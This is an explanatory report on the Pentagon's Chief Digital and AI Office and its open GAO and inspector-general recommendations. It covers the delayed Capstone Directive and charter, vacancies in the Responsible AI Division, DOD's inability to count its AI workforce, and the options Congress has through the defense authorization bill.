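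Timing could explain some of the difference. DOD has had longer to work on the 2022 recommendations, and the 2023 ones were little more than a year old when CDAO began losing many of its leaders. As of September 2025, DOD had sent GAO no further information on any of the three since its August 2024 plan.

If the pattern holds, the council's charter should be the easier of the two new requests to fulfill. CDAO runs the council and can draft the charter in a week, although dozens of offices may want to comment on it. The outcome of the workforce recommendation is harder to predict. New hires may need money and approval from above CDAO, but the CDAO chief could probably reassign two people from another branch without help from the Army or the Navy.

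### The missing rules on who does what

The open recommendation with the longest history dates from 2022 and directly concerns the division. DOD agreed that year to spell out what the military services and other organizations must do when they work together on AI. In September 2024, officials told GAO that CDAO's charter would appear by October, followed by a "Capstone Directive" setting out the components' roles. The charter came out in November 2024, but CDAO had not published the directive by August 2025.

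The August 2025 realignment then required DOD to also rewrite the charter. A year later, officials said they were still coordinating both documents and expected to finish by April 2027, which would be five years after GAO's report. Some of this delay is defensible, since publishing an office's responsibilities just before moving it would be of little use. But the realignment does not explain the first three years. The November 2026 renaming requires at least one more change to the drafts.

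The directive could help the division as much as a few extra staff would. For example, if it required each component to answer CDAO's requests about overdue Pathway tasks, three people could get more done because they would spend less time chasing replies. Nobody outside DOD knows whether the draft includes a requirement like this.

The DoD OIG examined the same delays in its November 2024 evaluation. It had also planned to examine how CDAO buys and develops AI, but focused on strategy and policy after finding that both needed attention. The charter appeared 29 months after the 1 June 2022 deadline that the Deputy Secretary had set for CDAO and the Pentagon's administration office to issue it. The implementation plan for the 2023 AI strategy was still a draft in June 2024.

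Officials blamed the charter's delay on the amount of coordination it required and a shortage of staff who publish policy. That shortage was in the administration office, not CDAO, so filling the Responsible AI Division's vacancies would not have produced the charter any sooner. But the explanation shows that Pentagon officials do tell auditors when they think a staff shortage has delayed something. This makes it slightly more telling that CDAO officials blamed the Working Council's lapse on other priorities rather than a staff shortage.

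The evaluation also describes some practical effects of the missing rules, which GAO's workforce finding does not. CDAO and the Chief Information Officer's staff disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and both offices worried that their responsibilities overlapped. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged into CDAO in 2022, so an Army officer following one in 2024 could have looked for an office that no longer existed. The draft policies dealt with only six of those documents.

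John Turner, CDAO's acting deputy for policy, neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. He argued that CDAO could manage the strategy without a formally approved plan because the signed strategy already gave it the authority it needed and the office was following written guidance. He conceded that DOD might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but suggested attributing this to its "organizationally siloed structure". The inspector general declined to add this explanation because the evaluation had collected no evidence for it.

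CDAO then sent the finished guidance, and the inspector general closed the recommendation on the implementation plan. This was apparently the same document that helped close two of GAO's 2022 recommendations, on the annual review and on performance indicators.

The inspector general's other recommendation was that CDAO review the old documents and approve the charter and a companion instruction on data and AI. The recommendation was still open when the evaluation came out. The companion instruction may be the Capstone Directive that officials described to GAO, which was still unpublished in August 2026.

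### Why DOD cannot count its AI workforce

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created, called DOD's lack of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025. Two years later, DOD still could not fully identify its AI workforce, according to GAO.

According to GAO's full report, DOD normally identifies a workforce by first defining who belongs to it, then coding those people in its personnel data systems. For AI, the department had written "work roles", each a set of tasks with the knowledge and skills they require, and had listed some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not made anyone responsible for coding the roles, creating a qualification program or updating the workforce guidance.

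Suppose the Air Force employs someone who tests image-recognition software. Without a code for that role, the personnel database may list the person only as a computer scientist, along with people who maintain payroll systems. An AI ethicist might appear as a policy analyst. A search for computer scientists would then return far too many people and still miss the ethicist.

DOD would not know how many AI testers it had, how many testing jobs were vacant or how many testers were about to retire, so any estimate of how many to train or hire would be mostly a guess.

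This problem makes it harder to judge how much the Responsible AI Division's vacancies matter, though it does not explain them, since CDAO does not need a database to track ten positions. The components are supposed to do most of the Responsible AI work, so three people at the center might be tolerable if the components had 500 people who knew how to test AI systems and apply the principles, but far too few if they had 30. DOD cannot reliably tell which number is closer to the truth, and it would also struggle to find people to lend to the division.

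The 2025 workforce cuts made this worse. DOD shed about 10% of its civilian workforce that year without consistently analyzing the effect on readiness and operations (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*). It would have had trouble protecting its AI testers from the cuts without knowing who they were.

DOD only partially agreed with the three workforce recommendations in 2023. In its August 2024 plan, it accepted the recommendation on assigning responsibility and said each component would designate a manager for its data and AI workforce. It also set a target of September 2026 for coding the AI work roles, but told GAO it needed more money to finish coding them. That date has passed, and GAO has not reported that DOD met the target. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO still described its earlier workforce recommendations as open in May 2026.

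The partly addressed recommendation concerns the Human Capital Operating Plan, DOD's plan for managing its personnel. The fiscal 2024–2025 version included pilot projects for recruiting AI talent, with measures such as time to hire. That could help CDAO fill the division's jobs if its leaders decided to. GAO gave only partial credit because DOD's plans still used terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", both of which include AI. Plans that count different groups of people can't be compared, and none of them would show how many AI specialists the department has.

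### Why GAO turned to Congress

GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. Bot Mutiny reports that these concern collaboration and the workforce, so they are presumably those still open from 2022 and 2023.

DOD accepted the 2022 recommendation but has not carried it out. GAO has no objection to argue against, so it can only keep asking for updates, and officials can keep moving the date. Congress can apply more pressure by setting a deadline in law, requiring DOD to report on progress, withholding part of an office's budget until the work is done, or questioning officials about the delay at a public hearing.

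A deadline in law would not guarantee a good directive. DOD might publish a thin one just to meet it, as it might have done with the charter if anyone had enforced the June 2022 deadline. Congress could also reasonably let the reorganized office settle before setting its responsibilities in law, though the case for waiting was stronger in August 2025 than it is now. The reorganization is not a reason to delay coding personnel records, which DOD needs to do whichever official CDAO reports to.

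Congress could follow GAO's suggestion in full without adding anyone to the division. The suggestion covers only earlier recommendations, and GAO first made its recommendation about the division's staff in the same report. A law that followed the suggestion closely would give DOD clearer rules for joint AI work and a better count of its AI specialists. To get the seven vacant positions filled, Congress would have to ask for that specifically, or at least require CDAO to publish a staffing plan.

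The annual defense authorization bill is the obvious place for such a provision, since GAO's review began with a committee report on the fiscal 2025 bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 bill by 15 October 2026. GAO published its report on 14 October, too late to influence either version unless committee staff had seen the findings earlier. Lawmakers could still respond when the two chambers settle on a final text. There seem to be no reports so far of either chamber taking up GAO's suggestion.

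DOD has not announced a charter for the council or any hiring for the division. It had not acted by 22 October, but eight days after publication was little time to act. The lack of news since then is slightly stronger evidence of inaction, though CDAO could have drafted a charter or reassigned someone without announcing it.

Money is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the department as a whole. The Senate's defense spending bill for fiscal 2027 provides nearly $1.1 trillion for DOD and the intelligence agencies, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. At an assumed $200,000 each in annual pay and benefits, filling the seven vacant positions would cost $1.4 million a year, a little over a millionth of that sum. CDAO's own budget may be tighter, but its leaders could ask for the money.
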